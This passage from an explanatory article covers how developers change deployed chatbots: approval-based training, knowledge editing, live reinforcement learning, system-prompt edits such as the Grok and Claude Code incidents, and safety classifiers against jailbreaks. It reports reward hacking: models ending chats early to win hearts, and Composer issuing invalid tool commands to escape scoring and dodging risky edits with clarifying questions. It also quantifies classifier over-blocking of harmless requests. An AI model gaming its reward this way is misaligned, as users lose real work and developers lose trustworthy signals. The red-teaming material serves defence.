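The models trained on love reactions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model trained with the highest weight on these reactions learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in reply to gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. The experiment shows that even a modest weight on user approval can change a chatbot's personality. Han and colleagues mainly measured tone, helpfulness and safety, so their results don't show whether the models agreed with false claims more often.

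It is less clear that people generally prefer sycophantic answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments and separated justified from unjustified agreement. Preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable overall. Where the gap was largest, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right.

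There was one exception. When the user made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim, agreeable answers had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two answers, but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries that researchers designed to study diverse values. ChatGPT's ratings probably more closely resemble those from Chatbot Arena, since they also come from people judging answers for themselves. That supports a narrower version of OpenAI's explanation, in which users rate flattery more highly mainly when they want to hear that they were right.

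Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found evidence for two other possible causes. One is the use of AI judges to score answers during training. When asked to write grading rules for "supportiveness," a model wrote rules that rewarded answers that "validate their views." The researchers trained a small Llama model on 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The trained model agreed without justification in 39.9% of cases when the rules emphasized these values, and in 36.9% when they emphasized the opposites. The effect was consistent but small, and randomly chosen values increased unjustified agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

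Memory may matter more, although OpenAI said that it had made sycophancy worse only in some cases and that there was no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question. The profiles increased unjustified agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic and closely matched to the questions, so ordinary memories may have less effect. Still, memory could have contributed to the April problem even if OpenAI had not changed how it weighted user ratings.

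If the earlier version, GG, was already too sycophantic, the ratings signal that OpenAI introduced in April can't be the whole cause. The ratings probably made an existing tendency worse, but the public evidence isn't enough to determine how much they contributed compared with memory or the other changes.

OpenAI later published much better evidence in another case. According to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. It then compared training answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. The habit had also spread to answers that didn't use this personality, possibly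 because OpenAI reused some model-written answers as fine-tuning examples.

OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI added an instruction against it in Codex, its programming tool. Even this investigation didn't include a model retrained without the suspect signal. Still, outsiders can see why OpenAI blamed that signal, but not why it blamed the thumbs ratings. Mentions of goblins are also much easier to count than answers that agree too readily.

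### Smaller changes to the weights

A developer that wants to correct one fact or habit may not need to repeat all of post-training. One method that takes less computing power is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights inside the model, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where BA is the product of two much smaller tables. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, B could have 8 columns and A could have 8 rows. Training would then adjust about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

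Knowledge editing is narrower still. Methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate a change to some of a model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. A developer could use this to update the name of a company's chief executive. A good edit also works when the user rephrases the question, and it doesn't change answers about other companies.

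Edits often fail to survive later training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models, fine-tuned them on other material and rechecked the edits. In one of the worst cases, they used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Llama 2. At first 93% of the edits worked, but only 50% did after they used LoRA to train the model on commonsense questions. MEMIT's edits to an older model, GPT-J, held up much better under full fine-tuning, with the success rate falling only from 99.1% to 98.7%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because it stores new facts where they barely affect existing knowledge, so later training can overwrite them without hurting performance on the new task.

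These models are small and mostly old, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial chatbot. But a developer that retrains its chatbot every few months would at least have to recheck its edits each time. Training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training the whole model, so leaving the edited layers alone does not protect the edits.

Repeated editing can also ruin a model while every edit appears to work. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) describes tests of five combinations of model and editing method after 1,000 consecutive edits. Three models fell to roughly the level of random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One was edited with MEMIT, one with AlphaEdit and one with an aggressive form of LoRA. The edits' success rate stayed at 100% throughout. The researchers ran MEMIT with less data than its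 published settings call for, which may have hurt its results. Even so, a developer that checked only the facts it had changed would have missed the damage.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge or an ability, such as how to make a weapon, instead of replacing it. The developer trains the model to stop producing the material while trying to preserve everything else. The model may keep the knowledge in its weights without expressing it, so a refusal or a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Cheng and colleagues did not test unlearning, but their results give developers a reason to repeat their own unlearning tests after each update. Failed unlearning could bring back a dangerous ability, which is more serious than the outdated fact left by a lost edit.

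### Training on live use

Developers can also shorten the time between a user's reaction and the next version of the model. According to its *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI continuously trains one part of ChatGPT, the router that chooses between models, on signals such as when people switch models and which responses they prefer.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains a whole model this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from people using its coding model, Composer. It turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and releases the new version if automated tests show no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. Speed also helps the training, because people are then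 reacting to the current model rather than an older one.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the model's code was 2.3% more likely to remain in users' projects, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, but the tests measured whether people kept the work as well as whether they seemed pleased.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor began counting these examples as failures. Later, Composer started putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

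Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users trying to get work done will object. That seems reasonable for programming, where bad code often fails visibly. User objections are a weaker safeguard for a chatbot that gives personal advice, since the users who tested HH preferred it. A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for people to test each version by hand, and at OpenAI the hand testers were the ones who had noticed something was wrong.

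## Rewriting the system prompt and default settings

Even Cursor's rapid retraining takes about five hours per cycle. A developer can change a chatbot's behavior much faster by editing the system prompt or the default settings that the app sends with each request.

### Why an instruction works without retraining

A language model writes an answer one piece at a time, calculating which piece is likely to come next given all the text so far. The system prompt is part of that text, so editing it changes the probabilities while the weights stay the same. If it includes an instruction to keep answers short, long ones become less likely. Developers strengthen this effect in post-training by teaching their models to give the system prompt priority over users' messages. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that prohibits content about real public figures. If a user then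 asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift, a model that follows this priority should refuse.

A prompt edit can take effect with the next conversation, and the developer can undo it just as quickly, so OpenAI edited the prompt first when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Prompts can also supply facts newer than the model's training data. According to Willison's *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, Claude Opus 5's prompt includes a notice about the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, so that the model doesn't deny it happened. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode out of instructions to guide students instead of doing their homework.

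Many lines in a system prompt correct unwanted behavior. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggested reading one as a list of things the model did before its developer told it to stop.

### Why the effects are hard to predict

A developer who adds a line telling a chatbot to refuse harmful requests probably hopes the chatbot will get better at telling them from harmless ones, but it may just refuse more of both. To separate these two effects, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They gave each model the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, such as prompts that stressed refusing, answering or asking for clarification. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit one, and an explicit one that also covered doubtful cases.

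They used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study yes-or-no decisions. H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model is better at refusing unsafe requests while answering safe ones. A lower c means it is more willing to refuse any request, safe or unsafe. Moving from vague prompts to the most detailed ones lowered the average c from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with exactly these averages would refuse 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe requests instead of 4.6%. Most of the improvement in catching misuse would come from making the model more cautious overall.

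The instructions also worked only some of the time. Prompts that told models to ask for clarification raised the share of answers that did so from 32% to 47%. These figures are rough because a small Llama model categorized the answers, and a human checker agreed with only 69% of the final labels in a sample. The three most advanced models also responded to only 28 to 30 requests each in the refusal tests. But all 13 models were more willing to refuse under the refusing prompts than under the answering ones, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

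System prompts contain many instructions, which can conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) examined such conflicts in 14 open-weight models and almost 1.9 million replies. Which instruction a model followed depended on its position in the text and the boundaries between messages, as well as on whether it came from the system or the user. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, only OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most cases where one instruction prevailed. The instructions were short and artificial, but the result suggests that a new line may work on one model and be overridden by an older line on another.

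An instruction's effect may also depend on its subject. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined the internal processing of 17 models with up to 72 billion weights. Prompts about persona or format changed that processing deeply, while prompts about safety barely changed it. If this also holds for larger commercial models, a line about tone is likely to have more effect than a line about safety.

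Developers therefore have to revise a prompt when they change the model under it. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.6 told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely," "honestly" and "straightforward." The company dropped the line for Opus 4.7, presumably because the new model didn't overuse those words, as Willison (2026) noted in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. A few months later, the same instruction was in the prompt for Fable 5.1.

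### Grok in February and May 2025

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, later renamed SpaceXAI and now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. It has its own app and also replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X, so the effects of a bad prompt change quickly become visible there. In 2025, three bad changes became visible this way within six months.

In February, a few days after the release of Grok 3, X users who asked it about misinformation found that its system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said the company had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. The explanation for the change comes only from the company. Babuschkin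 said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. He also said that "the system is working as it should" because xAI had left the prompt open for users to see, although nobody inside the company had stopped the change before it went live.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at 3:15 that morning. It said someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised additional checks and began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

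X users found that Grok was bringing up claims of white genocide in South Africa where they didn't belong, but couldn't establish why, because xAI disclosed neither the wording of the change nor who had made it. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept the white genocide narrative as real and work it into unrelated answers. This may be right, but chatbots often invent explanations of their own behavior. Grok later also expressed doubt that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, which xAI attributed to the same unauthorized change. Without the text of the change, outsiders can't tell whether it could have caused both problems.

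### Grok in July 2025

In early July, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. He had earlier accused it of "parroting legacy media," and Fortune (2025) reported on July 8 that its new instructions told it to assume the media were biased. The published prompt also allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Also on July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler," sometimes without prompting from users. xAI took the bot offline that evening.

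Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation xAI published late on July 11. xAI said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally added outdated instructions to the prompt and was live for 16 hours. The company then experimented with the prompt and identified three lines as the main causes. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to echo hateful posts earlier in the same thread.

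Willison had first blamed the published lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims, which was reasonable because those were the lines outsiders could see. But the line about offending people isn't in the history of prompts xAI had published, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI didn't publish the results of its experiments, so its account of which lines caused the problem is plausible but unconfirmed. The lines it named are all about manner rather than politics, which fits the finding that persona instructions affect models especially strongly.

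The explanations also differ on how much the model was to blame. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts," which suggests a fault in how the model had been trained. xAI said in a statement, copied in *Groks instructies*, that the problem was "independent of the underlying language model." The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a small prompt edit can't make other companies' models espouse Nazism. His objection is reasonable, because an instruction can only make more likely what the weights can already produce. Even if the three lines triggered the posts, xAI's post-training had done too little to prevent them.

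In the May incident, somebody bypassed the review of prompt changes. In the July incident, according to xAI, a change in other software added the instructions. The company's new checks on who could edit the prompt might not have caught that change. To be sure of what the model receives, a company has to inspect the finished text after all its software has added to it.

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. Its prompt didn't tell it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's explanation that the model, when asked for its opinion, inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. By July 15, xAI had added a line requiring independent analysis, and it said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works."

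This kind of repair can take more than one attempt. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI told it to avoid searching for information about its own identity, and later had to add the words "even when asked."

### How prompt edits shifted Grok's politics

The *New York Times* tested how these edits had changed Grok's political answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They put the questions to Grok through its API, along with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. This recreated older versions of the chatbot and largely isolated the effect of the prompt.

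One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose with the May 16 prompt. With the July 6 prompt, which included an instruction to be politically incorrect, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By July 11, the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). If xAI wanted to move Grok to the right overall, its instructions only partly worked.

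The newspaper also tested a version of Grok for businesses that lacks these editorial instructions. That version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant, but weaker evidence of what X users saw on a given day, because the prompts xAI published didn't always match the ones it used.

Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's answers about abortion in February 2026 with Grok 4.3's in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended this, and they can't rerun the test on Grok 3, which is no longer available.

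### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The Grok incidents were easy to notice, but Anthropic took weeks to work out why Claude Code had become somewhat worse. Three well-intended changes had caused the decline, and only one of them was an edit to the system prompt.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default |
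| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting more visible with a startup notice and a selector, but most people stayed on medium. A default can change a product for most users even when they can choose another setting. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort and set an even higher default for the new Opus 4.7.

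The second change was supposed to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also stores recently processed text so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new message. This stored copy expires after an hour without activity, and the company planned to delete old reasoning once at that point to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later turn. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices. The repeated deletions also prevented the program from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

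The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The third change was the length limit. Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as running a command or opening a file) and at most 100 words in final answers unless the task required more. Anthropic found no harm in weeks of internal testing and released the new prompt with Opus 4.7.

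### Ablation

Anthropic discovered the harm from the length limit through ablation, which means removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. For a system prompt, the developer runs the same test with the full prompt and again with one line missing:

effect of a line = score with the full prompt − score without that line

The developer then puts the line back and repeats the test with the next one. Anthropic did this with a broader set of evaluations than it had used before the release. On one evaluation, the length limit accounted for a 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company immediately removed the limit.

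Small effects like this are easy to miss. If a model passes about 80% of 500 programming tasks and the developer runs the test twice without changing anything, chance alone will typically make the two scores differ by two or three percentage points. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or publish the scores, so outsiders can't calculate how likely chance was to produce this drop. Both models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

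Removing one line at a time can also miss interactions. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing either may change nothing because the other still works. Anthropic says the length limit caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. But testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, because a 20-line prompt has more than a million possible combinations of lines, compared with only 20 tests for removing each line individually.

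### Why three changes looked like one decline

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

Each change affected different people at different times. Users who had manually set the effort to high would not have noticed the first change. Users who worked without long breaks would have avoided the bug, but if they returned to a session after a long break, Claude was forgetful for the rest of it. The first two changes overlapped for less than two weeks, and between April 10 and 16 an up-to-date copy of Claude Code had none of the three faults. Then the length limit arrived along with a new model, which could itself have explained a change in quality. Together, the complaints suggested that Claude had become generally worse,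 with no clear starting date.

Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with helping find the causes. It promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to continue the ablations, and to limit model-specific instructions to the model they are meant for. It also promises a longer trial period and a gradual release for changes that could make the model less capable. These measures suit the faults well, but Anthropic had already tested the length limit for weeks, so their success depends largely on whether the new evaluations resemble what customers do.

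### What published prompts can show

xAI has published Grok's prompts since May 2025, and Anthropic's archive of prompts for its Claude apps goes back to July 2024. Outsiders can compare versions line by line and notice changes that the company didn't announce. Willison has turned Anthropic's archive into a dated history of each model's prompt. It shows, for example, that Anthropic changed the prompt for Haiku 4.5 in January 2026, three months after the model's release, without giving the model a new version number.

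Such comparisons can reveal a new policy. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a long new section in the prompt for Fable 5.1 that forbids reproducing lyrics and drawing known characters. The section appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, which Willison doubts was a coincidence. Anthropic had also removed rules meant to keep users from becoming dependent on Claude, such as one against inviting them to continue the conversation. The text alone doesn't show whether Anthropic had changed its mind or the new model no longer needed the rules.

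The published text is also incomplete. Anthropic says it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats get unpublished versions. The published version leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its ability to end abusive conversations, it described detailed rules missing from the published prompt. Anthropic also doesn't publish a prompt for Claude Code, so its archive would not have shown the length limit of April 2026.

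xAI's prompts had a more serious gap in July 2025, when the published history lacked the very line the company blamed for the antisemitic posts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each one automatically when it goes live. That would prevent accidental omissions, but outsiders would still have to trust that the published prompt was the one in use.

Outsiders have a few ways to check what instructions a chatbot receives. Willison once intercepted the prompt that Claude Code was sending, which is much better evidence than a published copy. People can also ask a chatbot to recite its instructions, and if it gives the same answer several times, the answer is less likely to be invented. Customers who use an API also can't assume that their instructions are the only ones. In August 2025, Willison queried GPT-5 through OpenAI's API without supplying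 the date, and it gave the current one, so OpenAI was evidently adding hidden text.

Statistics can help detect changes when the system prompt isn't available. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, ask a chatbot the same questions on two dates and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average the lists from each date and measure how similar the two averages are. Then they shuffle the answers between the dates many times and repeat the comparison. If the shuffled groups are almost never as different as the real ones, something about the chatbot has probably changed.

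They tried this with Grok 4's published prompt and a version they had edited to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The test gave the right result in all 50 trials, 37 with a changed prompt and 13 with an unchanged one. But even a typing error in the prompt can trigger a positive result, so a positive result doesn't mean that the chatbot's views have shifted.

An outsider could use a similar test to check whether a company is using the prompt it published, by giving that prompt to the model through the API and comparing the answers with those from the app. Matching answers would be some evidence that it is. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the app might also add tool descriptions or run a different version of the model.

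## Blocking misuse with updated safety classifiers

A new line in a system prompt can make a model refuse more often, but Gupta and Tanwisuth found that it barely helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers train safety classifiers to make that distinction, and they can retrain a classifier to stop a newly found jailbreak without changing the chatbot's weights.

### From written rules to a tested classifier

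Anthropic starts with what it calls a constitution, a set of rules about which content a classifier should allow or block. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment.

The developer then needs training examples that fit the rules, each labeled harmful or harmless. Language models can write thousands of them. The harmless examples need as much care as the harmful ones, because a classifier that sees gambling only in harmful examples can do well in training by blocking the whole subject. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor deals with this problem. For instance, a bank might notice that Sangfor's classifier lets through requests for help with gambling. Sangfor's system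 then writes about 2,000 harmful requests on the subject and about as many harmless ones, such as requests for material that discourages gambling. Because both sets are about gambling, the classifier can't rely on the topic and has to learn what separates the two kinds of request.

After retraining a classifier, the developer tests it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports such tests for an Anthropic system that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the system, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

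Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month to see how it would affect ordinary users. This was a shadow deployment, in which a classifier can flag requests but not block them. The system flagged 0.05% of requests. The company's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had refused 0.38%.

A classifier checks every conversation, so it also has to use little computing power. In the newer system, a tiny detector called a probe monitors the chatbot's internal activity while it writes and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier. The probe can't block anything by itself, so a false alarm from it only adds a little computing. The system needs 3.5% of the computing power of Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. But a probe is designed for the internal activity of one particular model, so a developer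 that changes the chatbot's weights has to recheck the probe and probably retrain it.

### Thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Without a fixed rate, a new classifier could look better at stopping attacks just because it blocked more of everything.

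The scores in this example are invented:

| Request | Score | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an error message | 0.02 | Answered | Answered |
| Repair a login form | 0.20 | Answered | Blocked |
| Search a program for security flaws | 0.60 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Build a chain of working exploits | 0.97 | Blocked | Blocked |

With the lower threshold, somebody who only wants to repair a login form gets no answer, but the system is harder to fool. Suppose a jailbreak disguises a request well enough to lower its score by 0.5. The request for a chain of exploits drops to 0.47 and gets past the higher threshold but not the lower one. The search for security flaws drops to 0.10 and gets past both.

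Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic argues that most jailbreaks are narrow, getting answers to requests inside the margin or to ambiguous ones that could serve defense or attack, but not to clearly dangerous ones. A developer can also build a margin into the rules by having the classifier block most of a field, roughly as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5.

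False positives mostly affect specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam but 26% of questions from an expert-level one. Larger classifiers that were equally hard to jailbreak generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the errors seem to stem partly from small models' limited ability in chemistry. Even with a low average rate of false positives, a product can be nearly useless for chemists.

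### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

If p is the share of requests that are harmful, and H and F are again the blocked shares of harmful and harmless requests, then:

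harmful share of blocked requests = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

In this example the result is 1.9%. Catching every harmful request would hardly change it, because that would add only one request to the 99. Cutting the wrong flags by 85% makes a much bigger difference:

| | Before | After an 85% cut in wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged share of harmless requests | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 99 | 99 |
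| Harmless requests blocked | About 5,000 | About 750 |
| Harmful share of blocked requests | 1.9% | 11.7% |

Even after the cut, the classifier blocks seven or eight harmless requests for each harmful one. A block therefore doesn't prove that a user meant harm, and banning everyone who triggered one would mostly punish innocent people.

The table assumes that the developer can reduce wrong flags without missing more attacks. Under the normal-curve model behind d′ and c, a developer who cut the rate of wrong flags from 0.5% to 0.075% only by raising the threshold would catch about 96% of harmful requests, down from 99%. To stay at 99%, the developer has to raise d′ by making the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, for example with clearer rules, better training examples or a larger model.

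Anthropic's classifier system for weapons flagged 0.05% of requests, which is 500 in a million. If 100 of those million requests were harmful, at least 400 of the flags would be mistakes. Fable 5's classifiers cover a much wider range of subjects, and Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% because one session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions would be affected. In practice the triggers probably cluster, so that a security engineer encounters them constantly and most other people never do.

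### Rapid response

A developer often has only a few examples of a new jailbreak when it starts work on a fix. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to use those few examples to block a whole class of attacks. The researchers assumed that some attacks would always get through, and sought a defense that developers could adapt quickly.

Peng and colleagues' best method starts with one successful example of each type of attack. A language model summarizes the strategy behind the example and writes up to 1,000 similar attempts aimed at other harmful goals. The developer retrains the classifier on these attempts and ordinary harmless requests, then resets the threshold so that the system refuses about as many requests as before. They tested the method with six types of attack on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

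After the classifier was updated, the success rate of familiar types of attack fell by 99.6%, or more than 240-fold. For altered versions that the classifier had not been trained on, it fell by 93.6%, or more than 15-fold.

This gap probably arises because the generated attempts all imitate examples the developer has seen, so the classifier is trained heavily on that pattern but little on whatever an attacker changes next. The size of the gap also depends on the kind of defense. Filters that look for particular patterns of text needed few examples to stop familiar attacks, but they were much worse than the retrained classifier at stopping altered ones. Averaged over both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, and about 1.3% when they added the full set of generated ones.

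These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas real attackers can keep changing theirs until one works. Willison quoted a statement in which Anthropic gave the risk of such probing as a reason for initially hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can do great harm, because the developer acts only after an attack has succeeded. It suits harms that build up over many conversations, provided the developer notices the first few.

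Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated the classifier in a live product mainly through an automated version of this process. Ming and colleagues report that the system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. That is about seven a month, roughly double the previous three or four, though the saving in hours might suggest a larger gain.

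The system checks which way the current classifier errs on an unfamiliar subject, since it tends either to block nearly everything or to let nearly everything through. The system then fills the new training set with the kind of example the classifier gets wrong. People confirm that a threat is real before retraining starts, and they take over if the automated process fails.

Sangfor's software can find new kinds of harmful content by looking for groups of requests that differ from everything in the training data. It alerts staff only when a group has at least 30 requests, whereas Peng and colleagues needed one example. Attackers could therefore succeed dozens of times before the 24 hours begin. Sangfor's small classifier also beat fixed classifiers up to five times its size on six new threats, but this is less surprising because Sangfor had trained it on those threats.

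### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's best-known classifier update took more than two weeks, and Fable 5 was offline the whole time. The company had released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organizations. Fable's safeguards were therefore all that prevented public access to hacking abilities that Anthropic called the strongest of any model in the world.

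In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards to prepare for attacks. Testers in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' Fable data for 30 days to look for new attacks and false positives.

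On June 12, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using both models. The company couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

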